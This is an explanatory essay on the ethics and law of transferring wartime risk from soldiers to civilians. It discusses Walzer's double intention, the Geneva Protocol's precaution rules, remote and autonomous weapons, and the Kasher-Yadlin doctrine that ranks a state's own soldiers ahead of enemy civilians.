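# Risk Transfer from Soldiers to Civilians in Remote and Autonomous Warfare

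## How soldiers' safety and civilians' safety come into conflict

Risk transfer means choosing a way of fighting that lowers the danger to one's own soldiers but raises the danger to civilians. Armies faced this choice long ago in sieges and bombardments. Aircraft, guided missiles and drones have made it routine, because an army that can destroy a building from many miles away no longer has to send soldiers inside. Philosophers and military lawyers disagree about how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians, and weapons that work with no soldier nearby have widened the disagreement.

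An ordinary case illustrates most of the problem. Fighters on the roof of an apartment block open fire on a platoon in the street while families are still living on the floors below. The platoon's commander can call in an air strike, which will probably kill the fighters and collapse several floors. The soldiers can instead go up the stairs, where they can see whom they are shooting at but some of them may die. They can also pull back or take another street, leaving the fighters where they are.

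Calling in the strike transfers risk from soldiers to civilians for force protection, meaning whatever an army does to keep its own soldiers alive and unhurt. Most force protection, such as body armour or a deep trench, does not endanger civilians. Soldiers' safety and civilians' safety conflict when the safer method for the soldiers is more dangerous for the civilians around them.

In *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), the philosopher David Luban considers nearly the same choice, which he calls Close Engagement or Distant Engagement. He warns that the wording tends to settle the matter in advance. Saying that soldiers "offload" risk makes them sound like cowards, while saying that they "brave extra risk" makes them sound like heroes, yet both phrases can describe the same pair of options. Which phrase is fair depends on how much risk soldiers ought to take, which is the question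 in dispute. "Risk transfer" is most useful as a plain description of where the danger goes. Luban also includes withdrawal and the detour among the options, since leaving them out makes a fight in the building look more necessary than it may be.

He assumes that distant fire is less discriminating than close fighting, which is surely true of a bomb that flattens a block. The assumption is a little less reliable in cities. *Feasible precautions during urban attacks* (Griffiths, 2021), an army major's essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), considers a small raiding party with light weapons. City streets restrict armoured vehicles, and the enemy can ambush a party that lacks them and split it up among basements, houses and rooftops. Once the soldiers are fighting for their lives, harm to civilians becomes hard to predict or avoid. Sending soldiers in can therefore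 raise the danger to both groups, and a small guided munition that hits only the roof might be safer for both.

### Double effect and the two senses of right intention

Whichever way the platoon attacks, its commander knows that civilians may die. The doctrine of double effect is the traditional account of why attacking can still be permissible. Historians usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of killing in self-defence. On the standard version, a person may do something with a foreseen bad effect if the act is legitimate in itself, the person aims only at the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is weighty enough to justify the bad.

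A strike on fighters firing from the roof of an apartment building can meet the conditions of double effect, even if it kills families on the floors below. The fighters are a legitimate target, and the families' deaths do not help to stop the gunfire, since the strike would have worked just as well if the families had left an hour earlier. But if a commander bombs the block so that terrified neighbours will drive the fighters out of the district, he is using civilian deaths as a means to his goal. Double effect forbids that attack even if it kills fewer people than the rooftop strike would have.

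Neither the air strike nor the assault up the stairs aims at the families, so both pass the test of intention. If the gain is large enough, both may also pass the test of weighing good against bad. Luban's complaint is that a soldier could apparently earn a clean conscience by thinking hard about the target and then doing what he was going to do anyway. To address this problem, the American political theorist Michael Walzer tightened the doctrine of double effect so that attackers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, at some risk to themselves.

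Walzer's revision concerns what soldiers intend towards civilians, and writers sometimes call this "right intention". Aquinas used the phrase earlier for a ruler's motives in going to war. He required right intention as well as lawful authority and a just cause, because a ruler with a good cause might still fight out of greed or cruelty. A state's reason for fighting is weak evidence of how much care it takes in a given attack. A government can go to war purely to stop a massacre and then order its pilots to bomb with little thought for the people below, while a pilot in a war of conquest can repeatedly call off attacks because children are near the target. The attacker's care matters most in arguments about risk transfer.

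### What the law requires of attackers

Intentions are hard to inspect, and the law of war relies mostly on what attackers expect and what they do about it. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, negotiated between 1974 and 1977. The United States has not ratified it but says it follows the central article on precautions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, lists the duty to take all feasible precautions as Rule 15.

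Article 51 of the Protocol forbids attacks on civilians as such. Under the rule of proportionality, it also forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Chatham House (2018), the London policy institute, observes that few people dispute the core of this rule. The difficulty is deciding what to count as civilian harm and what to count as military advantage.

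Article 57 also requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. They must give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

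These duties apply even to a proportionate attack. If the platoon's commander expects the air strike to kill three civilians, and the fighters on the roof are holding up a whole brigade, the strike may well be proportionate. It could still be unlawful if another feasible method would have stopped the fighters without killing any civilians. Quéguiner (2006) makes this point in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, against lawyers who would judge the choice of weapon by proportionality alone. Many of the precautions he gives as good examples place little burden on the attacker. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise so that stray bombs would fall in the river, and American forces in Iraq in 2003 tried to bomb at night, when the streets were empty. Sending the platoon up the stairs is a harder case, because that precaution puts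 soldiers in danger.

Whether they must do so depends on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define because the delegates could not agree on a definition. Luban argues that the word cannot cover everything technically possible, however many soldiers die as a result. He also argues that it cannot excuse an army from every precaution that raises its soldiers' risk even slightly, because then almost nothing would remain of the duty. Nearly every real decision, including the one in the street, falls between those two readings.

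States have tried to narrow the gap by declaring what they take "feasible" to mean. When Britain signed the Protocol, its delegation took the word to mean whatever was practicable in all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol rejected the reference to military success as too broad, because by invoking it "one might end up by neglecting the humanitarian obligations prescribed here". When Britain ratified in 1998, it adopted a definition shared by Belgium, Canada and several other states. Under that definition, feasible precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on mines, incendiary devices and similar arms, use the same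 definition.

The new wording formally addresses the commentary's objection by adding civilians to the list of things to consider, but it does not specify how many soldiers' lives the platoon commander should risk for them.

Some limits are firmer. Griffiths argues that a commander cannot plead infeasibility to excuse doing what no reasonable commander would do. For example, an attacker who cannot fly a drone over a doubtful target must consider other ways of checking it, such as sending troops to look. The ICRC's online casebook counts the protection of one's own forces among the factors that affect feasibility, but adds that the extra protection for soldiers must be in proportion to the extra risk for civilians. This is the most direct answer in any of these texts on how to weigh these risks, but it comes from teaching material and appears in no treaty. Quéguiner finds no duty to buy precise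 weapons, but holds that an army which owns them must use them where practically possible. An army with small drones that can inspect a target without exposing soldiers will find it harder to call a closer look infeasible.

Soldiers' safety also enters the law through proportionality, as part of the military advantage. Australia declared on ratifying the Protocol that military advantage includes "the security of attacking forces". Geiss, in *The Principle of Proportionality*, reports considerable controversy over how far this idea goes, and illustrates it with a tank. Destroying a tank that is firing on your troops also protects them, so the advantage is greater than if the tank were only driving through a village, and the rule allows more incidental harm to civilians. By the same reasoning, attacking fighters who are shooting from a roof brings a greater advantage than attacking the same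 fighters asleep on it. The added advantage depends on whether the troops need the strike for protection, which they don't if they can safely step back round a corner.

It is unsettled how much weight this advantage can carry. The experts who reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor said that proportionality leaves open how far a commander must expose his own forces to limit civilian casualties. Yves Sandoz, an editor of the ICRC commentary, argued that if the absolute security of soldiers means heavy civilian casualties, "this price is too high". Luban goes further and proposes a maximum ratio between the risk a tactic puts on civilians and the risk it spares soldiers. He thinks the treaty implies such a limit, although its text gives no number.

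Criminal law is more lenient than the Protocol. Under the Rome Statute of 1998, which governs the International Criminal Court, an attacker commits a war crime by launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The Protocol uses neither "clearly" nor "overall". Luban gives the example of an army that shells an apartment building because a mortar has fired from its courtyard. He argues that under the Protocol the army may weigh the civilian deaths only against the value of destroying the mortar, while under the Statute it may weigh them against the advantage of the wider plan. The word "overall" makes less difference than he suggests. Australia, for one, already reads the Protocol as referring to "the military attack considered as a whole", and in 1999 the ICRC told the working group on the elements of the court's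 crimes that the added words must be understood as not changing existing law. "Clearly" does make a difference in court. Luban explains it as a margin of fairness to the accused, and he warns against treating the threshold for a conviction as the definition of right conduct. The Statute also has no separate crime of failing to take feasible precautions, so a commander who bombs the building when soldiers could feasibly have gone in by the stairs may breach the Protocol without committing a crime that the court can try.

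### Who is in danger, and who picks the target

In his version of the choice, Luban assumes that soldiers must get closer to be more precise. He mentions drones that could distinguish civilians from combatants better than troops at close quarters, but in 2011 he set them aside as science fiction. Weapons designers have since separated several things that used to go together, so it helps to ask who on the attacking side is in physical danger and who or what picks the target.

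A person who attacks with a rifle or from a crewed aircraft is within the enemy's reach, though a pilot at high altitude may be in very little danger. The operator of a remote weapon, such as a piloted drone, still selects and attacks the target, but may be a few kilometres away, where artillery can reach, or on another continent. With an autonomous weapon, the operator no longer chooses the particular target. The ICRC defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. Its sensors detect features such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and the weapon strikes whatever matches a stored profile. It can do this with simple rules, without artificial intelligence.

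| | Who on the attacking side is in danger | Who or what picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on the stairs | The soldiers | The soldiers |
| Crewed aircraft | The aircrew, depending on altitude and air defences | The aircrew or the planners |
| Remote weapon | Nobody at the target; sometimes the operator | The operator |
| Autonomous weapon | Depends on where people are stationed | The weapon, by matching signals to a profile |
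| Decision-support system | Depends on the weapon that makes the attack | A person, with the software's advice |

A weapon's autonomy does not determine whether the people using it are at risk. Warships carry anti-missile defences that detect and engage incoming missiles on their own, yet the sailors aboard are in as much danger as anyone in the battle. A human can also pick every target from a place of complete safety.

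Decision-support systems are programs that sort through large amounts of data to propose targets, recommend a weapon or estimate how many civilians are nearby. A person then decides whether to attack, so the ICRC does not count a weapon that relies on such software as autonomous. In practice, the distinction depends on how that person behaves. People under time pressure tend to trust a machine's output too readily, a habit known as automation bias, and an officer who approves each proposal without checking it has left the choice of target to the software.

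## The argument that accepting risk shows an intention to spare civilians

Soldiers who enter a building under fire when they could have bombed it presumably do so because they want the families inside to live. Their intentions seem easier to judge than those of an officer who approves a strike from a screen, who may or may not care about the people living beside the target. *Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer, 1977) contains the best-known version of this argument. Walzer does more than treat accepting risk as a sign of good intentions, though, and much of the later dispute comes from failing to separate the parts of his argument.

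### Why not intending harm is too easy

Under the ordinary doctrine of double effect, proportionality is the only limit on deaths that nobody intends, and Walzer considers it a weak one. He asks how a man can be blameless if he knows he will probably kill many innocent people and goes ahead anyway. He adds that the dead can hardly care whether their deaths were a direct or an indirect effect.

The narrowing of intentions that Luban complains of can become absurd. *Collateral Damage and the Principle of Due Care* (Schwenkenbecher, 2014) repeats an example that the philosopher Tony Coady took from another philosopher, David Lewis. A leader whose city has suffered a nuclear attack fires a missile at an enemy city to deter further attacks. Lewis argued that she need not intend any deaths, because her plan works as soon as the enemy commander sees the missile's track and the flash and infers that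 the city has been destroyed. Coady calls this "dotty" and wants people to use the word "intend" in its ordinary sense. That answers Lewis's argument about the leader, but it doesn't help with a soldier who throws the grenade without looking and honestly has no wish to hurt anyone but the enemy.

Walzer's main example comes from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British infantryman in the First World War. Richards had to clear cellars in a French village because German soldiers might be hiding in them. The safest method for the soldiers was to throw in a grenade before looking, but villagers were sheltering in some of the cellars, so he and a companion shouted down first. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins from their grenades when a young woman called out and came up the steps. Her family had been down there for days and had been too frightened to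 answer. If she had kept quiet, Richards wrote, "we would have innocently murdered them all".

Walzer then imagines that Richards had made it his policy to throw without warning. Clearing the cellars was a legitimate act of war, since German soldiers were using many of them. The policy would have had the good effects of keeping Richards safer and helping to take the village sooner, and the family's deaths would not have been a means to either. Over a whole campaign, the civilian deaths might well have been proportionate. Traditional double effect would therefore have let him throw without warning, but Walzer is sure that he was right to shout. Walzer thinks Richards was fighting well, as people expect soldiers to do, rather than being heroic. That verdict depends on how dangerous the shout was, and Walzer has since told Luban that he was assuming the danger was minimal.

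Walzer revises the condition about intention because the old conditions cannot account for the verdict. The soldier must still aim only at the legitimate target, but he must also know what harm may follow and try "to minimize it, accepting costs to himself". Walzer calls this a double intention, because the soldier means both to achieve the good effect and to reduce the foreseeable bad one as far as he can. Luban explains the change as a step from not intending to harm civilians to intending not to harm them, which takes action as well as thought, as when Richards had to call out and give away his position.

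Walzer holds whole units to the same standard. His example, taken from a British journalist whose account he does not vouch for, is an American battalion on the road to Pyongyang during the Korean War. Machine gunners fired on the battalion from a hillside. Three tanks shelled the slope, and within fifteen minutes fighter planes were firing rockets into it, but they missed the gunners. More than an hour later a platoon climbed the hill, as it could have done at the start. The journalist was certain that this way of advancing killed many civilians. Walzer grants that the officers were only trying to protect their men, and says that nobody would want to serve under an officer who did not value his soldiers' lives. He still holds that a patrol must go out before the heavy guns open fire, even where the bombardment would be proportionate.

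As in the Protocol, this duty of care applies in addition to the requirement of proportionality. Soldiers who have taken every care must still call off an attack if they expect excessive civilian deaths.

### The bomber crews and the heavy-water plant

During the Second World War the Free French air force bombed factories in occupied France that were working for the Germans. Its crews knew that they would kill French workers, whom the Germans had forced into the factories, and people who lived nearby. Pierre Mendès-France, a future prime minister who flew with them, recalled that worry about these deaths led the crews to specialise more and more in precision bombing from very low altitude, which was more accurate but more dangerous for them.

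Partisans or commandos carrying explosives could have been more accurate still, and would have endangered no civilians outside the factory walls. Walzer does not think the French had to go that far, because such raids would have been extremely dangerous and unlikely to succeed more than once or twice. He puts the limit roughly where any further risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

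Walzer's other case is the heavy water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. It is the only case he found from that war in which planners tried a commando raid instead of an air attack. German scientists wanted the heavy water for their work on an atomic bomb. British and Norwegian officials debated whether to bomb the plant or send men, and by his account they sent men because a raid was less likely to hurt civilians. The first attempt failed, and thirty-four men died. In 1943 a smaller party of Norwegian commandos destroyed the plant and, to their surprise, lost no one. The Germans later resumed production and tightened security, and American planes then bombed the plant, killing twenty-two Norwegian civilians.

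Walzer accepts that double effect seems to justify the bombing by that point. He points out that the unrevised doctrine would have justified it from the beginning, because the target was so important and the likely number of deaths fairly small. The officials nevertheless risked soldiers first. Walzer thinks planners can reasonably ask soldiers to take such a risk in a single operation that they do not expect to repeat, but not throughout a long battle made up of many such incidents.

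In both cases the attackers were taking risks for their own countrymen or allies. Olsthoorn, in *Intentions and Consequences in Military Ethics*, supposes that this is probably incidental, but Walzer writes that it is no accident, because soldiers have extra reasons, emotional as well as moral, to protect the people they left behind. He insists that German civilians had exactly the same rights as French ones. That may be so, but the low flying is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that the crews cared about French civilians, but we don't know how low they would have flown over Hamburg.

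### Evidence, meaning and duty

More than thirty years after Walzer's book, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit joined him in applying the argument to Israel's wars. In *Israel*, Margalit and Walzer (2009) wrote that soldiers must intend not to kill civilians, and that this intention "can be made manifest only through the risks the soldiers themselves accept". This could mean that accepting risk is evidence of the intention, that it is part of having the intention, or that soldiers owe it to civilians to accept risk, whatever that reveals about the soldiers. Walzer's writing supports all three readings, but they lead to different conclusions when soldiers fight from home.

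Most of the language of "making manifest" fits the reading that accepting risk is evidence of intention. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer says that we look for "some sign of a positive commitment to save civilian lives". In a later essay, which Olsthoorn quotes, he describes accepting risk as the best measure of how serious the intention is. This sort of risk is meant to show the intention to other people. In June 2009, answering critics in the New York Review of Books, Margalit and Walzer wrote that the point of building such risks into an army's tactics is moral "but it is also expressive", since it makes clear to the world who the terrorists are and who opposes them.

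The meaning reading comes from the definition of double intention, which requires a soldier to accept "costs to himself" in order to have the right intention at all. This is plausible, since someone who means to give up smoking unless it proves unpleasant does not really intend to give it up. Likewise, a commander who will spare civilians only when doing so requires no sacrifice has a preference about civilians, but it is hard to see it as a commitment to them. On this reading, accepting the sacrifice distinguishes an intention from a wish, even if nobody ever finds out about it.

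On the duty reading, the soldier's state of mind matters less. Walzer writes that civilians have a right that soldiers take "due care", and compares civilians to people living on a street where a gas company is digging. The workmen must follow strict safety standards, which they may relax if a neighbouring street is about to explode. The residents can demand these standards regardless of how the workmen feel about them.

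Walzer's account of the *Laconia* rests on the same idea. In 1942 a German submarine torpedoed this British liner off West Africa, not knowing that it carried 268 servicemen with their families, as well as 1,800 Italian prisoners of war. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, ordered a large rescue. Allied planes then attacked the rescuers, and he told his captains to save only the Italians. Walzer says that an attack can justify breaking off a rescue for a time, but the mere chance of another attack cannot justify abandoning it in advance. In his view, Dönitz had a duty to help the families because the submarines had put them in the water. Luban similarly argues that someone who has an accident while shipping dangerous chemicals may not run away and leave bystanders to deal with it, even if the accident was not her fault.

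Coady also wants attackers to accept somewhat greater burdens to spare civilians, but he makes this a condition of double effect separate from the condition about intention. Schwenkenbecher thinks that Coady's proposal and Walzer's are essentially the same. They probably are in most attacks, but Coady's version is clearer because an observer can assess whether an attacker chose the less harmful method without first determining what he intended. Schwenkenbecher also points out that double effect, even in its amended form, covers only the harm that an attacker foresaw. A duty of care also covers an attacker who foresaw no harm because he never checked who lived nearby.

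### What taking a risk can prove

Accepting risk to protect civilians is evidence of an intention to spare them, because people who do not care about civilians are less likely to accept it. A small invented example can show how strong this evidence is.

Suppose that of 200 units, half are committed to sparing civilians and half are indifferent. Committed units take a risky precaution, such as shouting into cellars, 80% of the time, and indifferent units take it 10% of the time. Eighty committed units and ten indifferent ones will then shout, so an observer who sees a unit shout can raise the chance that it is committed from 50% to 80 out of 90, or about 89%. Of the 110 units that keep quiet, only 20 are committed, so the chance that a quiet unit is committed is about 18%. Both results follow from Bayes' rule for revising a probability on new evidence.

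Now suppose that no unit can take the risk, perhaps because all of them are fighting from a distance. All 200 omit the precaution, and 100 of them are committed to sparing civilians, so the chance that a given unit is committed stays at 50%. The observer can no longer use the precaution to tell the units apart, but has no new reason to think worse of any of them. It would be a mistake to lower the chance to 18%, which is the figure for units that stood at the cellar door and gave no warning.

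However, the figures of 80% and 10% make the argument look stronger than it is, and they fit Richards's village better than most battlefields. The table applies different figures to the same observer. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Committed units that take the risk | Indifferent units that take the risk | Chance of commitment after seeing the risk taken | Chance of commitment after seeing it omitted |
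|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Many indifferent soldiers are reckless or want glory | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Committed units usually find a safe precaution | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |
| Headquarters orders everyone to take the risk | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody can take the risk | 0% | 0% | Never happens | 50% |

Accepting risk is least reliable as evidence of an intention to spare civilians when the risky method also appeals to reckless soldiers. A soldier who wants a medal may gladly storm a building for reasons unrelated to the families upstairs. He has much less reason to shout a warning into a cellar, since that helps only the people inside. The best evidence therefore comes from risks that serve no purpose except protecting civilians. Richards's shout is close to ideal. Low flying is weaker evidence because it also makes a crew more likely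 to hit the factory, and the French case relies a good deal on Mendès-France's account of the crews' motives.

A careful commander may also find a precaution that is both effective and safe, such as waiting until the families have left for the market or using a munition small enough to hit only the roof. In the third row of the table, most committed units take such precautions, so an observer who sees no one running risks should lower his estimate that the unit is committed only from 50% to 47%. Richards had no such option because he could not see into the cellar and had to shout to find out who was there. As an army gains safe ways to find out who is inside a building, its soldiers' safety becomes weaker evidence of what they intend.

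The person who chooses to accept a risk is not always the one who faces it, so it can be unclear whose intention the risk reveals. Richards chose to shout and stood at the top of the steps himself. But in Korea, officers had to choose between a patrol and a bombardment, and their men would have gone out on the patrol. At Vemork, officials made the choice and commandos ran the danger. Walzer's definition has the soldier accepting risk "to himself", whereas in these examples commanders accept risk to their men. A private who obeys an order to climb the stairs has shown that he is brave, or at least obedient, and little else. The order is evidence of his officer's intention only if the officer cares about the private, because an officer who placed little value on anyone's life could give the same order.

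Luban would rather have officers at headquarters make this decision when they write the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may open fire. These officers are calmer than a soldier under fire, and they are not weighing their own lives against a stranger's. This seems a good way to run an army, but it also means that the person choosing the tactic is usually not endangered by it. We may therefore learn a good deal about an army's rules from the risk a soldier takes, but little about the soldier himself.

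Olsthoorn objects more broadly that attention to the attacker's sincerity is misplaced. He suspects that double effect has always had more to do with the soldier's conscience and self-image than with the people being bombed, and that Walzer's version, though an improvement, still values a sincere effort above a successful one. Richards's cellar supports him to some extent. The two men shouted, got no answer and had every reason to think they had done their duty. If the young woman had not spoken, they would have killed her and her family despite their sincere effort to avoid it.

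Margalit and Walzer found the same weakness in warnings given during the Vietnam War. The American army told civilians to leave what it called "free fire zones", but some always stayed because they were old or sick, were looking after someone who was, or had nowhere to go. Margalit and Walzer concluded that an army that has warned civilians must still try to find out whether they have left. This follows easily from the duty reading, but on the evidence reading it is harder to explain why a sincere warning should not be enough.

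### When no soldier is there

If nobody on the attacking side is in danger, the main sign used in the evidence reading is missing, and the intention must be judged by other signs, such as a commander's willingness to let a valuable target go. Margalit and Walzer go too far in ruling these out with the word "only". In another passage that Olsthoorn quotes, Walzer writes that the second intention must be manifest "in the planning and conduct of the attack", and an officer can plan carefully from a safe place and leave a record of it.

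It matters why no soldier is there. In the last row of the table, nobody could have taken the risk. An army that has infantry near the building and sends a drone instead has made a choice, and an observer may learn from it. If indifferent armies choose the drone 90% of the time and armies committed to sparing civilians choose it 60% of the time, seeing a drone lowers the chance that the army is committed from 50% to 40%. But if the drone is safer for the families, committed armies might choose it more often than indifferent ones, and seeing one would raise that chance. The observer needs to know how the choice affected the danger to civilians before treating it as evidence for or against commitment.

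Olsthoorn uses this point against Walzer. Unmanned aircraft that fly low and slowly may endanger local people less than other kinds of air attack do, but they fail as proof of good intention because they involve no risk to a pilot. Ground troops or low-flying crewed aircraft would pass. If they put local people in more danger, though, an army that used them would be endangering everybody "just to prove" its "good intention". This objection seems decisive against treating risk as the only acceptable proof. It does less harm to Walzer's 1977 argument, in which soldiers must accept risk if saving civilian lives requires it, because he gives no reason for them to accept risk that saves nobody.

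Taken literally, the claim that intending to spare civilians means accepting risk implies that a drone operator cannot have this intention, however long she watches a house and however many strikes she calls off, merely because no one can shoot back at her. Hardly anyone would accept that. A more reasonable version is that she intends to spare civilians if she would make a serious sacrifice when sparing them required one. Such a situation may never arise, so this can be true of her without anyone being able to check. This version also fits operators poorly because they have no power to send soldiers, and it is better applied to the commanders who do.

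The duty reading applies to remote and autonomous warfare almost unchanged, because it never depended on soldiers visibly facing danger. Civilians are entitled to have the attacker reduce the danger he creates for them. If a machine can enter a building and spare the families inside as well as a platoon would, the families have no further claim that soldiers go in with it. If a platoon would spare more of them, the commander may still have a duty to send it, even if he has a machine. Schwenkenbecher doubts that attacking from a distance will often be safer for civilians. She argues that operators far from the target judge the risks to bystanders less well, and that remote precision weapons can create an illusion of clean war while people near the targets continue to die.

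Lee (2004), in *Double Effect, Double Intention, and Asymmetric Warfare*, asks how far using precision-guided weapons can by itself fulfil what soldiers owe to civilians. He frames the choice as one between the militarily best option and others that are worse for the attacker, some of which may be safer for civilians. On this view, an army deserves no credit for using a guided bomb simply because it is more accurate than an unguided one. The guided bomb may already be the militarily best option, in which case the army has given up nothing by using it, and the commander must still ask whether a method that is worse for the attacker would kill fewer civilians. The commander must also weigh how likely that method is to succeed and how much the objective matters to winning the war.

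Lee counts danger to soldiers as one of the chief forms of military cost, so there can be others. In their 2009 reply to Margalit and Walzer, Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, accepted that soldiers must bear costs to spare civilians but denied that a cost has to be a danger.

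## The argument for putting one's own soldiers first

The doctrine behind that reply dates from 2005, when Kasher and Yadlin argued in the *Journal of Military Ethics* that in some kinds of fighting a state should put the lives of its own soldiers ahead of the lives of civilians who live among its enemies. Kasher had helped write the Israeli army's first code of ethics, and Yadlin commanded the college that trains its senior officers. In the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *Ethical Dilemmas in Fighting Terrorism* (2004), Yadlin recalled that Kasher had joined him on an ethics committee when the army updated its military doctrine in 2003. Their job was to write moral principles for Israel's campaign against terrorism.

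### The ranking of duties

Kasher and Yadlin wrote for fights against groups that do not act on behalf of a state, and left wars between states to the traditional rules. They kept most of the usual limits on attacks. An army must have a defensive purpose, weigh the harm to bystanders against the benefit, and try to reduce that harm even when the attack is proportionate. What was new was an order of priority for cases in which the army cannot protect everyone. The philosopher Khalidi (2010), in *"The Most Moral Army in the World"?*, a critic of the doctrine, reproduces the list from the 2005 paper. In slightly plainer words, the state's duties, from strongest to weakest, are to:

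1. minimise injury to its own citizens who are not fighting;
2. minimise injury to outsiders with no part in terror who live under its effective control;
3. minimise injury to its own soldiers in combat;
4. minimise injury to outsiders with no part in terror who live beyond its effective control;
5. minimise injury to outsiders who are indirectly involved in terror;
6. injure outsiders who are directly involved in terror only as much as necessary.

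A state has effective control of a place when it has established authority there and can exercise it. Indirect involvement includes preaching in praise of past suicide bombers.

Most just war theorists would give soldiers lower priority for protection than any civilian who has no part in the fighting. Kasher and Yadlin rank soldiers above uninvolved civilians whom the state does not control, which in practice meant the people of Gaza. Their ranking does not always favour Israelis over Palestinians. A Palestinian shopkeeper in a West Bank town under Israeli control ranks above an Israeli soldier, but he would rank below the soldier if he moved to Gaza, because they hold that Israel does not control it.

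### The soldier's question

*Operation Cast Lead and the Ethics of Just War* (Kasher, 2009) defended this ranking soon after the operation, an Israeli offensive that lasted from 27 December 2008 to 18 January 2009. Kasher imagines a building that holds both dangerous fighters and their harmless neighbours. The army has tried leaflets, phone calls, loudspeakers and non-lethal weapons, but some of the neighbours are still inside. Its best military option is to fire at the building from the ground or the air, but somebody suggests first sending in soldiers to separate the neighbours from the fighters.

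Kasher has one of those soldiers ask the state to justify this. The soldier is a citizen who is in uniform because he has a duty to defend other citizens. He accepts the danger of attacking the fighters because his fellow citizens need protection that cannot be provided any other way. Going into the building would put him in further danger for the sake of the fighters' neighbours. Kasher knows of no convincing answer. He concludes that once the state has done everything else it can to separate the neighbours from the fighters, it must not send the soldier in.

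This argument is most persuasive when the soldier is a conscript, as most of Israel's junior soldiers are. The state has legally required him to leave civilian life, so it seems reasonable that it should have to justify each new danger it exposes him to. Kasher and Yadlin wrote in 2005 that a combatant "is a citizen in uniform" and that his life "is as precious as the life of anyone else". They do not think volunteering removes the problem, since a state could not justify slavery by finding people willing to be slaves.

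In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) also compare two states that fight equally lawfully. One explains to its soldiers why it is risking their lives, and the other treats them as cannon fodder. Anyone who looked only at how the two armies treated the enemy would find no moral difference between them, a conclusion Kasher and Yadlin call absurd. They are right, and writers on risk transfer do sometimes discuss soldiers' lives as if they were military supplies. But the comparison shows only that a state owes its soldiers good reasons for risking their lives, and sparing foreign civilians might be one.

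Kasher and Yadlin use effective control to explain why a state need not endanger its soldiers to separate fighters from civilians in a place it does not govern. A state that governs a town has police there and can arrest a fighter at home, so it bears some responsibility if fighters and families end up living side by side. Where it does not govern, somebody else had the power to prevent this. They argue that if the state endangered its soldiers to separate the two groups there, it would be taking on responsibility for the mixture "for no reason at all".

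In 2016 they also blamed the fighters, stressing that the groups Israel fights wear no uniforms, hide their weapons and operate close to civilians in order to put those civilians at risk. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, accepts that fighters who do this deserve most of the blame for the resulting deaths, but points out that this argument is separate from the one about control. A state might lack control of a town where the fighters simply lived and had never meant to hide behind anyone, and the 2005 argument would still put its soldiers first.

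Kasher does ask soldiers to bear some burdens for civilians. He describes a commander who can complete a mission quickly and easily, or by a slow and difficult method that harms fewer civilians. Both methods are equally dangerous for his soldiers. If they must go straight on to another urgent mission, he may choose the quick method, but otherwise he should choose the slow one. In 2016 Kasher and Yadlin added that postponing an attack is common, and that Moshe Ya'alon, as chief of staff, had ordered a postponement in the effort to kill Salah Shehadeh. On their view, an army may be obliged to give up time, effort and even a chance to kill a wanted man for the sake of civilians, but it is not obliged to put its soldiers in additional danger.

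### The captured kibbutz

Margalit and Walzer replied to the doctrine in May 2009 with a thought experiment, which the lawyer Robert Sloane describes in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, captures Manara, a kibbutz in Israel next to the Lebanese border, and the Israeli army prepares to retake it. In the first version, Hezbollah's fighters mingle with the Israeli residents, whom they hold hostage. In the second, they use friendly foreign volunteers as shields. In the third, the people in the kibbutz are foreigners who came to protest against Israel's policy towards Lebanon. In the fourth, Israel has already evacuated the kibbutz, and Hezbollah has brought in villagers from southern Lebanon as shields.

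Margalit and Walzer say that whatever limit on deaths Israel would set if the captives were its own citizens should apply in all four versions, because soldiers should fight near foreign noncombatants "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". They do not say how many deaths would be acceptable.

They also asked why, if the state is not responsible for fighters and civilians being mixed together, its soldiers could not use those civilians as shields. *Basman on Walzer, Margalit, Yadlin and Kasher* (Basman, 2009), a blog post defending the doctrine, calls this hyperbole, and the criticism does seem unfair on this point. Kasher and Yadlin forbid an army to force uninvolved people into danger in its operations. This follows from Kasher's view that a democratic state may not use human beings as tools, even to deter future attacks. Soldiers who push a man in front of a patrol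 are using him for protection, while soldiers who kill a man in the flat next to their target are not using him.

Kasher and Yadlin replied in the New York Review of Books in June. They called the example of kibbutz Manara a straw man, since they had never claimed that "our" soldiers come before "their" civilians in every just war. Their claim applies only where the state lacks effective control, and Manara is in Israel. To retake it, they argued, the army would have to act as police do against criminals, and no collateral damage would be legitimate, whoever the captives were.

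Margalit and Walzer replied that an army does not have effective control of a place it is attacking, because if it did, it would have no need to attack. In their story, Hezbollah had taken control of Manara. Israel still had legal jurisdiction, but Margalit and Walzer consider that militarily and morally irrelevant.

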